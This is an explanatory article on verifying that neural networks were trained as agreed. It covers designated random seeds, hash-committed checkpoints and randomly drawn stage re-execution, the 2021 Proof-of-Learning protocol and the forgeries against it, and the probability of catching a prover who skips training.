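# Fixed random seeds and random stage checks for verifying neural network training

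## How training can be checked by repeating parts of it

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the long computation that sets them. Verifying training means establishing afterward that a model came from a particular training procedure. The prover trains the model and claims to have followed an agreed procedure, and the verifier checks that claim, usually with much less computing power. Because training is expensive, many people pay someone else to do it, and a paid prover has a reason to do less than the contract requires.

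It is hard to tell from a model's final weights how it was trained. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) observed that a developer who releases the final weights cannot prove that they came from training at all. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) makes the same point about outsourced fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a customer's data. A provider may skip updates, shrink the batches, start from a cheaper base model or change the learning rate, and the customer will still receive a working model and a plausible curve of falling error.

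The simplest check is for the verifier to repeat the whole training and compare the results, which doubles the computation needed for every model checked. According to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), a government verifier would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Cryptographic certificates called zero-knowledge proofs can show that a computation was correct while keeping its inputs private, but producing them still takes a great deal of computation. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) puts the overhead of existing zero-knowledge machine learning at a thousandfold or more.

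Repeating only parts of the run takes much less computation than repeating all of it. The prover saves the state of the training at intervals, and the verifier recomputes a few of the stretches in between. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) already describes the core of this method. The verifier takes one saved state and the training data used up to the next, checks the data against hashes stored earlier, and repeats the transition. Repeating more transitions gives a stronger guarantee but takes more computation.

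### Who wants the check

Customers of training services are the obvious users of these checks. *Hawkeye* (2026) starts from the question of how they can hold a provider accountable for running the task as specified. Another user is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator. Bitcoin, the best-known example, rewards the first computer to solve a numerical puzzle that has no other use. Zhao and colleagues propose paying for model training instead. The prover is then a stranger whose reward depends on passing the check.

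Scientists want to check training runs to verify each other's results. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) complain that readers of machine learning papers now carry the burden of proof, since anyone who doubts a result has to repeat an expensive run. They want to shift that burden to the trainer. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) have one scientist check another's run before it can be added to a shared record of the research. Regulators may want to know whether a developer followed rules about large training runs, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) addresses that case.

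These users face different opponents. A provider who cheats a customer does so to save money, so it has no reason to commit a fraud that costs more than honest training. A developer with forbidden data to hide might be willing to pay more. Choi and colleagues therefore ask for protection against any computationally feasible forgery, whereas Jia and colleagues considered forgeries that cost less than the original training.

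### Steps, epochs and checkpoints

Developers train nearly all neural networks by some variant of stochastic gradient descent. The trainer starts from initial weights w₀ and measures the loss, a number for how far the model's outputs lie from the correct answers in the training data. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

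wₛ = wₛ₋₁ − η · ∇L(wₛ₋₁)

Here wₛ stands for the weights after step s, η for the learning rate, which scales the update, and ∇L for the gradient of the loss on a batch, a small random portion of the training data. Using a batch keeps the computation in each step small, and the random choice of batches makes the method stochastic. Jia and colleagues average the loss over the examples in a batch, while Zhao and colleagues sum it. With batches of 100 examples, summing makes the update 100 times as large for the same η, so a specification that two parties are to follow exactly has to state which method is used.

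One pass through the whole data set is an epoch. A toy run on 1,000 examples in batches of 100 has ten steps per epoch, so eight epochs take 80 steps. If the trainer saves a checkpoint after every second epoch, the run is divided into four stages of 20 steps each. The first stage starts from the initial state W₀, and the four stages end at checkpoints W₁, W₂, W₃ and W₄. In general, E epochs with a checkpoint every k epochs give T = E/k stages. Choi and colleagues note that large training runs routinely save checkpoints anyway.

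The contents of a checkpoint depend on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Under the plain formula above, the next stage needs only the weights from the previous one. Many current optimizers also use information from earlier steps. AdamW, a common one, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to compute the next change. Two runs with equal weights but different averages will diverge at the next step, so an honest prover who saved only the weights could fail the check. Xia and colleagues therefore store the trained weights, both averages, the state of the random number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step counters and the place reached in the data.

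### Random choices and the seed that fixes them

The order of the training data can change the result even in a model with a single weight w. If the loss on an example x is ½(w − x)² and the learning rate η is 0.5, each step moves w halfway towards x. Starting from w = 0, training on the example 0 and then the example 4 gives w = 2, while the opposite order gives w = 1. Both runs follow the training procedure correctly, so a verifier who does not know the order cannot tell which result to expect.

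Batch order is only one source of randomness in training. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) also lists the initial weights, which the trainer draws from a probability distribution; data augmentation, which randomly alters training examples, for instance by flipping or cropping an image; and random operations inside the network, such as dropout, which switches off a random selection of units during training.

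A computer normally takes all these choices from a pseudorandom generator, a rule that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence. A simple generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. From the seed 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11. If these numbers are assigned in turn to four batches, and the batches are processed from the lowest number to the highest, the order is 2, 1, 3, 4. The seed 2 produces 13, 4, 7, 6, which gives the order 2, 4, 3, 1. Anyone who knows the rule and the seed can work out the order independently. Initial weights, augmentations and dropout can use such a sequence in the same way, and the review *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) concludes that setting the seeds makes the outcome of every run identical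 if everything else stays the same.

Zhao and colleagues need a stronger generator than this one, so they use a cryptographically secure one, whose output nobody can predict before the seed exists. The protocol sets the seed so that the prover cannot influence it. This gives the prover and verifier identical batches and stops the prover from choosing initial weights to its advantage. Choi and colleagues describe attackers who pick a supposedly random initialisation that is close to the weights they want to reach.

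Fixing the random seed does not control rounding, which can also make runs differ. Computers round the result of almost every operation, and different machines, or the same graphics processor on two occasions, may add numbers in a different order and so round differently. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that runs on an ordinary processor gave identical predictions once the experimenters had removed all randomness from the training algorithm, but that differences remained on the specialised chips normally used for training. Such differences can grow large over a long run but mostly stay small over a short stage, so Nguyen and colleagues repeat stretches of a few dozen steps, because repeating the whole run would be inconclusive.

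### Committing to a run before the questions come

A verifier who checks only a few stages needs to know that the prover had fixed all of them beforehand. Otherwise the prover could wait to learn which stages will be checked and compute only those. The prover can commit to the stages in advance with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can in practice find two files that give the same string. Publishing the hash of a checkpoint therefore keeps the weights private, but the prover cannot later present different weights that match the hash. Xia and colleagues hash each record together with a salt of 256 random bits, so that an outsider cannot confirm a guess about the contents by hashing it.

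In the toy run the prover computes c₁ = hash(W₁) and likewise c₂, c₃ and c₄. Zhao and colleagues have the prover post the whole list. A Merkle tree, which Nguyen and colleagues use, reduces the posting to one string. The prover hashes the strings in pairs and then hashes the results:

c₁₂ = hash(c₁, c₂)

c₃₄ = hash(c₃, c₄)

root = hash(c₁₂, c₃₄)

The prover publishes only the root. The verifier then picks a stage at random, say stage 3, which runs from W₂ to W₃. The prover sends these two checkpoints along with the strings c₁ and c₄. The verifier hashes W₂ to get c₂, combines it with c₁ to get c₁₂, obtains c₃₄ from W₃ and c₄ in the same way, and hashes c₁₂ and c₃₄ together. If the result equals the published root, these are the checkpoints the prover committed to. The verifier doesn't need W₁ or W₄. For long runs, this means the prover sends much less data, because each checkpoint it reveals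 from a tree of 1,024 needs only ten accompanying strings.

The verifier then loads W₂, derives the batches of the fifth and sixth epochs from the designated seed, carries out the 20 steps and compares the result with W₃. Xia and colleagues stress that the hashes cannot replace this work, since a prover can hash invented weights as easily as real ones. Suppose the prover skips stage 2 and, in place of W₂, commits to a copy of W₁ altered slightly so that the two hashes differ. Every hash still matches the committed weights. If the prover then trains stages 3 and 4 properly from the false W₂, a verifier who repeats those stages finds nothing wrong. Only repeating stage 2 exposes the prover, so the chance of detection depends on how many stages the verifier draws.

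Two details of this arrangement are important. The first is the order of events. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, explicitly assumes that the random draw happens after the provider has finished training and posted its commitments, and that the provider cannot predict it. The second is that neighbouring stages share a checkpoint. W₂ is both the end of stage 2 and the start of stage 3, and the model that the customer receives has to match c₄. A prover therefore cannot join the first half of one run to the final weights of another without leaving at least one dishonest stage where the two are joined.

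### What a repeated stage can prove

Reproducing a stage gives evidence only that the prover carried out the computation as specified. People who ask for verification often also want to know whether the training data were as declared, or whether the model is any good.

Repeating a stage of training can partly check which data the prover used. If the parties fixed the data set in advance, a stage trained on other data should not reproduce. But Choi and colleagues consider it nearly certain that a practical verifier will miss a substitution of only a few data points. They also require that the prover be unable to find a second data set that would have produced the same weights through honest training. Liu and Sharma treat the use of a particular sample and its absence as separate queries. The distinction matters in practice because a single repeated stage can show that a sample went into training,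 whereas showing that a test question never did requires a record of every step. Repeating stages also does not help if the declared data are harmful. Xia and colleagues rightly exclude that case from their audit, since a provider who trains faithfully on poisoned data has followed the specification.

Repeating parts of the training does not show whether the model is good. Zhao and colleagues distinguish "Proof-of-Computation", evidence that the prover did the training honestly, from "Proof-of-Performance", evidence that the model reaches a required accuracy on test data. Neither implies the other. An honest run with a badly chosen learning rate passes every re-execution but produces a poor model, and a prover who copies somebody else's model can score well without training anything. For a customer who only wants accurate predictions, a test on fresh data may well be the better check, and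 it takes much less computation. However, it will not reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs chosen by the attacker. Accuracy tests also suit a blockchain badly. Zhao and colleagues cite the objection that nobody can tell in advance how much work a given accuracy will take, or whether it is attainable, whereas the system can set the work beforehand by fixing the number of epochs.

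## The 2021 Proof-of-Learning protocol and its margin of error

Jia and colleagues presented their protocol at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2021. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey of research questions, credits them with the first formal definition of a proof of learning. They designed the protocol to help an arbitrator decide between a model's owner and a thief who claims to have trained it. They also designed it for developers who spread training over machines that other people control and want to check that each machine did its share.

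The protocol has no designated seed. The prover makes its own random choices, and the scheme's security depends on keeping them secret. A thief who has the finished weights, the training data and all the settings still lacks the batch order, the seeds and the rounding errors of the original run. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) argued in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* that nobody can therefore predict the intermediate weights, so whoever can produce them probably did the training.

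### What the prover records

At every step, the prover logs which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. Every k steps it also saves the weights, so k is the length of a stage. When training ends, the prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. This stops anyone else from copying the log and claiming to have published it first. A prover with private data can withhold the examples until the verifier asks for them, because the hashes already commit the prover to them.

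The verifier first examines the initial weights. Without this check, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and pass off the stolen weights as a lucky starting point. Jia and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a set of numbers with the distribution they supposedly came from. It yields a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the numbers did come from that distribution. The verifier runs the test on each layer of the network and rejects the record if any p-value falls below a chosen level, 0.01 in the experiments. On average, some layer fell below 0.01 after only seven training steps in the smaller of their two networks and one step in the larger, when both models were still barely better than guessing.

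The significance level needs adjusting for the number of tests even when the layers are initialised independently, though Jia and colleagues thought this was necessary only when they were not. With 20 independent layers and a level of 0.01, an honest prover would fail at least one test about 18% of the time. The test also cannot show whether the prover drew the weights once or drew them a thousand times and kept a convenient set. A designated seed prevents the prover from choosing in this way.

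Many models start from the weights of an earlier model instead of random ones. The prover then has to supply a record for the earlier model as well, and so on back to a random start. The acceptance probabilities of these records multiply, so if each honest record passes with probability 0.95, a chain of five passes with probability 0.77. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method for long chains.

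### Why the verifier repeats short stages

The verifier next repeats selected stages, using the logged batches and settings. Because of rounding, the results rarely match the saved checkpoints exactly. Jia and colleagues represent this noise by adding a small random term zₛ to each step:

wₛ = wₛ₋₁ − η · ∇L(wₛ₋₁) + zₛ

"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" assumes that the noise terms are independent and follow the same distribution at every step. It proves from this that the entropy of the run, a measure of the uncertainty about its path, grows in proportion to the number of steps. The number of possible paths then grows exponentially. If rounding could push each step to either of two results, ten steps would allow 1,024 paths.

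The Proof-of-Learning experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 data set and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each data set has 50,000 small training images, divided into 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. Both models trained for 200 epochs in batches of 128, with 390 steps per epoch and 78,000 in total. The experimenters measured the reproduction error, which is the distance between the saved weights and the recomputed ones. To put this error in proportion, they divided it by a reference distance, the average distance between two models with the same architecture and data but different initial weights and batches.

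For ResNet-20, repeating single steps gave an error of at most about 0.001 of the reference distance, but repeating the whole run gave 0.955, even with the same initial weights, batches and settings. The repeated run therefore ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Software settings that force deterministic operations reduced the error to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not reduce the error for ResNet-50.

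The error over a single epoch stayed well below the error over the whole run. For ResNet-20, it was lower than the full-run error with deterministic operations. The learning rate had little effect on the error over stages of 12 steps until the experimenters raised it to 1, where training became unstable and small differences grew quickly.

### The tolerance

Since honest runs differ, the verifier needs a tolerance δ, the largest difference it will still accept. Jia and colleagues place it between two measured quantities:

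largest honest reproduction error < δ < reference distance

In practice, the 2021 Proof-of-Learning paper sets the tolerance δ about two orders of magnitude below the reference distance. It also offers the average size of a few training updates as a rule of thumb for δ, and suggests that the law could prescribe acceptable values. The right value depends on the hardware, architecture, data, settings and stage length, so the verifier has to calibrate it for each case. Longer stages need a larger tolerance.

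### Checking the largest updates first

To choose which stages to repeat, the verifier computes the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, ranks these distances within every epoch, and repeats the Q stages with the largest ones. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest updates are usually small, because large ones overshoot the minimum of the loss, and that a fabricated record is likely to contain at least one large jump.

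They tested the ranking rule on records with a single break, where two unrelated runs were joined. The jump at the break was about as large as the reference distance and far larger than any honest update, so checking only the largest update in each epoch was enough to find it. A verifier who picked the same number of steps at random would have found it with probability 1/390. The comparison favours the ranking rule because each record contained only one false step, which was unusually large.

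The verifier repeats Q·k of the S steps in each epoch, a fraction Qk/S of the training. If the data are private, the prover must also send the examples used in those steps. An example escapes selection in one epoch with probability 1 − Qk/S, so over E epochs the verifier can expect to need this share of the data set:

1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ

The table applies these formulas to the ResNet-20 run with Q = 1. The storage column assumes 270,000 weights at four bytes each.

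| Steps between checkpoints (k) | Checkpoints saved | Storage | Training repeated | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 0.26% | 40% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 10% | practically all |
| 390 | 200 | 0.2 GB | 100% | all |

As Jia and colleagues point out, a prover who saves only the usual one checkpoint per epoch needs no extra storage. But each epoch then has only one stage, so a verifier who must check the largest stage of every epoch has to repeat the entire run. Reducing the verifier's computation therefore requires many more checkpoints than developers normally keep. Saving the weights at half precision halves the storage, with little additional error. Even the check in the table that needs the least computation requires 40% of the data, which matters to an owner who wants to keep the data private.

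### Forged records and the reply

Jia and colleagues could not prove that forging a record takes at least as much computation as training. They tested the forgery methods they could think of and conjectured that working backwards from the finished weights never takes less computation than training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported that a forger could use significantly less computation than honest training requires to produce a record that passes verification.

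Three of the original authors and a new collaborator replied in 2022 with *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* (Fang, Jia and colleagues). They conceded that the protocol cannot verify the settings a prover reports, even though the verifier uses them to choose the tolerance. They also accepted that a forger could exploit the fixed tolerance, the rule for selecting stages and public access to the training data.

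The reply's objections concerned the test conditions. Zhang and colleagues had reported reproduction errors about ten times smaller than the original ones, even for honest records. According to the reply, this suggested that they had created and verified the records on the same machine, which an attacker could not normally arrange. They had also let the attacker choose the checkpoint interval, whereas the protocol leaves that choice to the verifier. With an interval of 10 steps instead of 100, the attack failed on CIFAR-100. The reply recommended publishing only hashes of the training data and timestamping the record.

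The objections were reasonable, but the remedy did not prevent forgery. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that forgery was possible across different verification settings, with a fraction of the computation that earlier work had suggested. The forgery methods did not require access to the training data. Hiding the data would help only in ownership disputes anyway, since a provider hired to train a model on a customer's data must have that data.

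### Why the tolerance and the selection rule fail

The tolerance, δ, is the first of two design choices that later schemes change or abandon. A verifier who sees a difference smaller than δ cannot tell whether it came from rounding or from a deliberate change. Fang and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions about the noise, every step has a smallest tolerance at which the verifier still accepts a required share of honest results. Given an assumed distribution of forged results, there is also a largest tolerance that keeps the share of accepted forgeries below a chosen limit. If accepting 99% of honest results requires a tolerance of at least 0.010, for example, and keeping accepted forgeries below 1% requires a tolerance of at most 0.006, no tolerance meets both requirements.

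Nobody knows how to calculate the best tolerance for a real run, because the noise depends on the prover's hardware and software. Fang and colleagues call it an oversimplification to assume, as the original protocol did, that the noise has the same distribution at every step. As an improvement they propose scaling the tolerance to the size of the update. If g is the claimed update and g′ the recomputed one, the verifier accepts the stage only if

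‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The rule also limits how far the two updates can differ in direction. With α = 1, the difference is the shortest side of the triangle that the three vectors form, so the angle between g and g′ must be less than 60 degrees. The rule stopped every attack that Fang and colleagues tried, but they could not prove that it would stop others. Zhao and colleagues later used designated seeds to avoid needing a tolerance, while Nguyen and colleagues kept a tolerance and calibrated it on honest runs.

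The second choice is a selection rule that lets the prover predict which stages the verifier will repeat, because the prover knows the size of every update in its own record. Jia and colleagues had themselves warned that a prover who knew Q could ensure that the checks fell on legitimate updates. They suggested a larger Q, additional random checks, or periodic tests of the model's accuracy.

Fang and colleagues explain the failure more generally. Checking part of a record can replace checking all of it only if the part contains an invalid update whenever the whole record does. A verifier who ranks updates by size considers each one in isolation and so has no such assurance. Finding a part that meets this condition would require knowing which updates were necessary for a given result, which is an unsolved problem in optimisation research. A secret random draw leaves that problem unsolved but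 gives the verifier a probability of detection that the prover cannot reduce by predicting the checks.

### What a full proof would require

Correcting both choices would not solve the ownership problem. The record has to show that its holder trained the model first, so it must be impossible to construct a valid record from the finished weights with less computation than training requires. Fang and colleagues trace the difficulty to the shape of the loss. When a simple model's loss has a single minimum, every complete training run ends at the same weights. A deep network's loss has many minima, and many paths lead to each of them. No current theory establishes whether knowing a minimum makes it easier to find a valid path to it.

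Honest retraining does not give a forger a training record for a particular model. In experiments with ResNet-20, the final weights of independent runs were an average of 71.5 apart, while the weight vectors had a length of about 55.5. A forger who wants a record for a particular model therefore has to use its weights. Fang and colleagues derive some properties that any forgery method requiring little computation would need. For instance, if the amount of computation it needs is sufficiently predictable, most of its output must fall within a small set of records that honest training rarely produces, and a verifier might be able to test for these. They do not settle whether such a method exists, and conclude that a provably secure protocol must wait for a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning.

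This gap in the theory had not led to a practical attack. The successful forgeries exploited the tolerance and the selection rule, and a designer can change both without a new theory of learning.

### Telling honest records from forged ones

The most systematic later work on ownership records is *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* by Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), which appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. They assume a strong opponent who has the finished model, the training data and the full training program, including the random seed. They make progress by assuming part of what Fang and colleagues could not prove, namely that finding data that make a training step produce a chosen result always takes more computation than running the step, unless the step gives that result for any data.

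Under these assumptions, Chang and colleagues divide the forgeries that matter into those that falsify the training program and those that falsify the data. For the first kind, they prove that an honest record has higher mutual information between the data and the sequence of checkpoints than a forged one. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so it should be possible to learn more about realistic training data from honest checkpoints than from forged ones. They argue that the same criterion catches falsified data, since no realistic data set would reproduce those checkpoints.

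Their verifier has no access to the real training data. It takes a stretch of the prover's checkpoints, starts from the first, and trains on a small set of artificial images, adjusting the images until training ends close to the last checkpoint. It then trains three new networks on the artificial images and measures their average accuracy on real test images. If several people claim the model, the verifier awards it to the person whose checkpoints lead to the highest accuracy.

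Chang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three architectures and seven forged records. With the largest sets of artificial images, 500 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100, the honest record's accuracy was always higher, at between 1.07 and 1.41 times that of the best forgery. The margin was widest for the largest model on CIFAR-100. With smaller sets of images, a forgery often scored higher than the honest record. With 100 images and a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, the honest record had 0.54 times the accuracy of the best forgery. Chang and colleagues also tested an earlier scheme that evaluates records by six summary statistics. Five were the same for an honest and a forged record, and the sixth favoured the forgery.

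A 7% margin is small for a court deciding who owns a valuable model. Chang and colleagues call for a strict security proof of the implementation, and they have not applied the method to large language models, where the verifier's workload could be very high. The method also works by comparing candidate records, at least one of which must be honest. A customer who hires one provider has only one record and nothing to compare it with.

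## Designated seeds and secret stage checks: the incentive-secure protocol

In paid training, the two parties agree on the work before it begins, so they can also agree on its random choices. An honest run then has only one correct outcome, and the verifier can check one prover's record without comparing it with another's. Zhao and colleagues combined this idea with random stage checks in a protocol they published in 2024 and have since revised. They aimed for incentive security, which means a prover who cares only about money always does best by training honestly, though some cheating may go undetected. They did not aim for Byzantine security, the stronger requirement that the verifier detect cheating whatever the motive.

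The protocol is meant for a blockchain on which people post training tasks. One or more provers work on a task, and the first to finish claims the reward and submits evidence for a verifier to check. The basic version assumes that the verifier checks it honestly. A fuller version adds rewards for verifiers, who might otherwise skip the work.

### From the task to the published hashes

Zhao and colleagues write a task as A = (D, ℰ, φ). D is the training data. ℰ holds the settings: the learning rate, loss function, batch size, number of epochs, initial weights and a "randomization guideline", the rule for turning a seed into batches. φ is the designated seed, which the protocol computes from earlier blocks of the chain. Bitcoin similarly makes its puzzle depend on the previous block, so all participants face the same kind of puzzle and nobody can start on it early.

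The guideline must cover every random operation in the training run. Zhao and colleagues specify it for batch selection. A network that also uses dropout or data augmentation needs rules for those too, because two honest parties would otherwise end up with different weights.

The prover starts from the specified weights W₀, derives each epoch's batches from the seed and trains. After every k epochs it saves a checkpoint and hashes it. A run of E epochs therefore has T = E/k stages, and at the end the prover posts the list

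c = (c₁, c₂, …, c_T), where cₜ = hash(Wₜ)

The weights themselves stay with the prover for now. The 2021 protocol required a log of the examples used at every step, since the prover had chosen them. Here the verifier can work out the batches from the seed. It also does not need a statistical test of the initial weights, because the specification determines them.

With an optimizer such as AdamW, the hash would also have to cover the running averages. If it covered only the weights, a prover could wait for the draw and then look for averages that make a false stage appear to reproduce.

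### The draw and the comparison

After the prover posts the list, the verifier draws α distinct stages uniformly at random from the T stages, using its own secret, which is independent of φ. Only then does it tell the prover which stages it drew. For each drawn stage t, the prover must release the weights before and after it, Wₜ₋₁ and Wₜ.

The verifier hashes both checkpoints and compares the hashes with cₜ₋₁ and cₜ. The list contains no c₀, so for the first stage the verifier takes the starting weights from the specification. It then derives the batches for epochs k(t − 1) + 1 to kt, trains from Wₜ₋₁ and tests whether the result equals Wₜ. It can do this for stage 700 without training the 699 stages before it, because the batches depend on the seed and not on the weights.

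The verifier rejects the run after a single failure. It must name the stage and report whether the hashes or the re-execution failed. An honest prover can then answer a false accusation by showing that the named stage reproduces.

A model with one weight, w, is small enough to follow by hand. As before, each training step moves w halfway towards the current training example. The data set contains only the examples 0 and 4, the run starts at W₀ = 0, and each of its four stages is one epoch long. Suppose the seed orders the examples as shown in the second column.

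| Stage | Order of examples | Start | After one step | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4, 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4, 0 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 1.375 |
| 4 | 0, 4 | 1.375 | 0.6875 | 2.34375 |

A prover who skips stage 2 and guesses that it ends at 1.4 can train the other stages properly. Stage 3 then runs from 1.4 to 1.35 and stage 4 from 1.35 to 2.3375, so the final weight is wrong by only about 0.006. A verifier who repeats stage 3 starts from the committed 1.4, also arrives at 1.35, and finds nothing wrong. A verifier who repeats stage 2 starts from 2 and arrives at 1.5 rather than the committed 1.4, so they reject the run. With a tolerance of 0.2, they would accept the guess.

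The prover would also fail if it trained stage 2 on the same two examples in the other order. The stage would then run from 2 to 1 and end at 2.5. This would be good training by ordinary standards, but the seed prescribes a different order.

### Why the order of events matters

The protocol reveals the seed only when work is due to start. Otherwise a participant could train a model in private, post the same task on the blockchain and claim the reward for a run it had already finished. Zhao and colleagues call this a known-model attack. A private run done before the seed is revealed will have used the wrong batches, so the participant must train again to be paid.

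Zhao and colleagues assume the attacker knows the seed, the data and the guideline, so their scheme, unlike the 2021 protocol, works without keeping the random choices secret. It does require that nobody could predict the seed earlier or influence it. The producer of the previous block might try several versions of that block and keep the one whose seed looks most useful. A prover who only wants to save computation seems to gain little from this, because every seed requires the full amount of training.

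The prover has to submit the hashes before the verifier randomly selects which stages to check. Otherwise, if the verifier selected 50 of 1,000 stages, the prover could invent a starting point for each of the 50, train honestly from there and pass after doing 5% of the work.

Using one hash for both the end of a stage and the start of the next also prevents a form of cheating. If the prover could post separate hashes for the two, it could train all 1,000 stages in parallel from the same starting weights. Each stage would reproduce perfectly, but the final model would have had only one stage's worth of training. With shared hashes, each stage must start from the weights the previous stage ended with, from W₀ through to the delivered model.

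The verifier's secret must be independent of the seed φ because the prover knows φ throughout training. If the seed determined which stages were checked, the prover would know from the start which ones it could safely skip. Nguyen and colleagues instead select stages using public randomness generated after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block. This is just as unpredictable for the prover, and it lets outsiders confirm the selection. With a private secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the verifier drew the stages at random or picked ones that a friendly prover had told it were sound.

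Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025), who propose a competing design for a training-based blockchain in *SEDULity*, criticise the exchange of messages between prover and verifier because it makes the time needed for a check depend on network delays and the prover's bandwidth. They also point out that somebody who examines the blockchain years later cannot repeat the check and has to trust the original verifiers, whereas anyone can recheck a Bitcoin block. A public draw would meet part of this second objection, since a later observer could establish which stages the verifier should have repeated. Repeating them would still require somebody to store the weights.

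### Copied runs and the prover's identity

Cao and colleagues also argue that the protocol cannot prevent plagiarism, because the prover's identity is not used to produce the evidence. Zhao and colleagues assume that a thief has the finished model but not the training process, and so fails the check for lack of the earlier checkpoints. However, all provers who work on the same task with the same seed should arrive at exactly the same weights. A thief who obtained all the checkpoints before their owner posted any hashes could therefore submit a flawless record, and a verifier could not tell from it who did the computing.

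The remedy is to derive the seed from the prover's identity as well as from the block:

seed for prover i = hash(previous block, identity of prover i)

Each prover then trains on its own sequence of batches. Stolen checkpoints do not reproduce under the thief's seed, so the first stage that the verifier repeats exposes the theft. Separate seeds also stop one person from submitting the same run under two names to collect two rewards.

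Putting the prover's identity in the seed has two disadvantages. Two honest provers no longer produce the same model, so nobody can check one model by comparing it with the other. Provers also have to register their identities before the seed is known, because otherwise they could invent many identities, generate a seed from each, and choose the one they preferred.

Even with the identity included, a matching record is poor evidence of who owns a model. The seed is public, so anyone with the data can retrain the model and get the same checkpoints as the original prover. Zhao and colleagues set this case aside because the copyist saves no computation and the model is still correct. That is reasonable when the protocol is used to pay for work. In the ownership disputes that Jia and colleagues had in mind, the parties would have to rely on the date of the first published hashes.

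### What an exact comparison rules out

Jia and colleagues listed four kinds of forgery. A forger might recreate the same record of the same model, find a different valid record for it, construct an invalid record that still passes, or produce a record for a slightly different model. With a designated seed and an exact comparison, the last three all require at least one dishonest stage. In each of these, there is a first checkpoint at which the forged list differs from the honest one. The checkpoint before it is correct, and honest training from there could have led only to the correct next checkpoint, so the stage that produced the differing checkpoint must be dishonest.

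This argument covers the attacks by Zhang and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues, which altered the training but kept each difference within the tolerance. It also covers cruder ways of saving money, such as using less precise arithmetic, shrinking the batches a little or dropping some of the examples. These may change the weights only slightly, but under an exact comparison any change makes the stage dishonest.

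Zhao and colleagues count a stage as honest if the prover followed the procedure from whatever weights the previous stage ended with. In the small run above, stages 3 and 4 were honest even though they started from a false value. The number of dishonest stages can therefore be much smaller than the number of wrong checkpoints. A prover that posts a hash that corresponds to no weights creates two dishonest stages, because two stages share that checkpoint and it cannot release the weights for either.

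The exact comparison depends on bitwise reproducibility, meaning that the same computation gives the same bits on both parties' machines. Zhao and colleagues write that prover and verifier will "get exactly the same result for the same epoch", and their verifier rejects a stage if the recomputed weights differ at all from the committed ones. But a designated seed does not control rounding, so getting identical results also requires control over the hardware and software.

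If each honest stage had a 1% chance of coming out differently on the verifier's machine, an honest prover would pass all 50 checks with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Checking more stages would catch more cheats but also reject more honest runs. Tolerating small differences would solve this problem, but would again let through any cheating small enough to stay within the tolerance. Zhao and colleagues ran their reported experiments on one computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, so their results do not show how often honest stages would fail on different machines.

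### The chance of passing

Suppose that d of the T stages are dishonest and that the verifier recognises every dishonest stage it repeats, so that the catch probability κ is 1. Write C(n, α) for the number of ways to choose α items out of n. The verifier can draw C(T, α) different sets of stages, all equally likely, and C(T − d, α) of them contain only honest ones. The probability that the prover passes is therefore

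P(pass) = C(T − d, α) / C(T, α)

Suppose only stage 2 of the four-stage run is dishonest and the verifier picks two stages at random to check. Three of the six possible pairs leave out stage 2, so the cheating passes half the time.

A simpler upper limit follows from imagining that the verifier draws the stages one after another. Let s = d/T be the dishonest share. The first stage drawn is honest with probability (T − d)/T, which equals 1 − s. If it was honest, one honest stage fewer remains, so the probability for the second is slightly lower, at (T − d − 1)/(T − 1). The probabilities continue to fall, so their product cannot exceed the first one multiplied by itself α times:

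P(pass) ≤ (1 − s)^α

This table gives exact values for a run of 1,000 stages.

| Dishonest stages | Passes 10 checks | Passes 50 checks | Checks needed to catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 95.0% | 990 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 59.7% | 368 |
| 50 | 59.7% | 7.2% | 86 |
| 100 | 34.7% | 0.4% | 43 |

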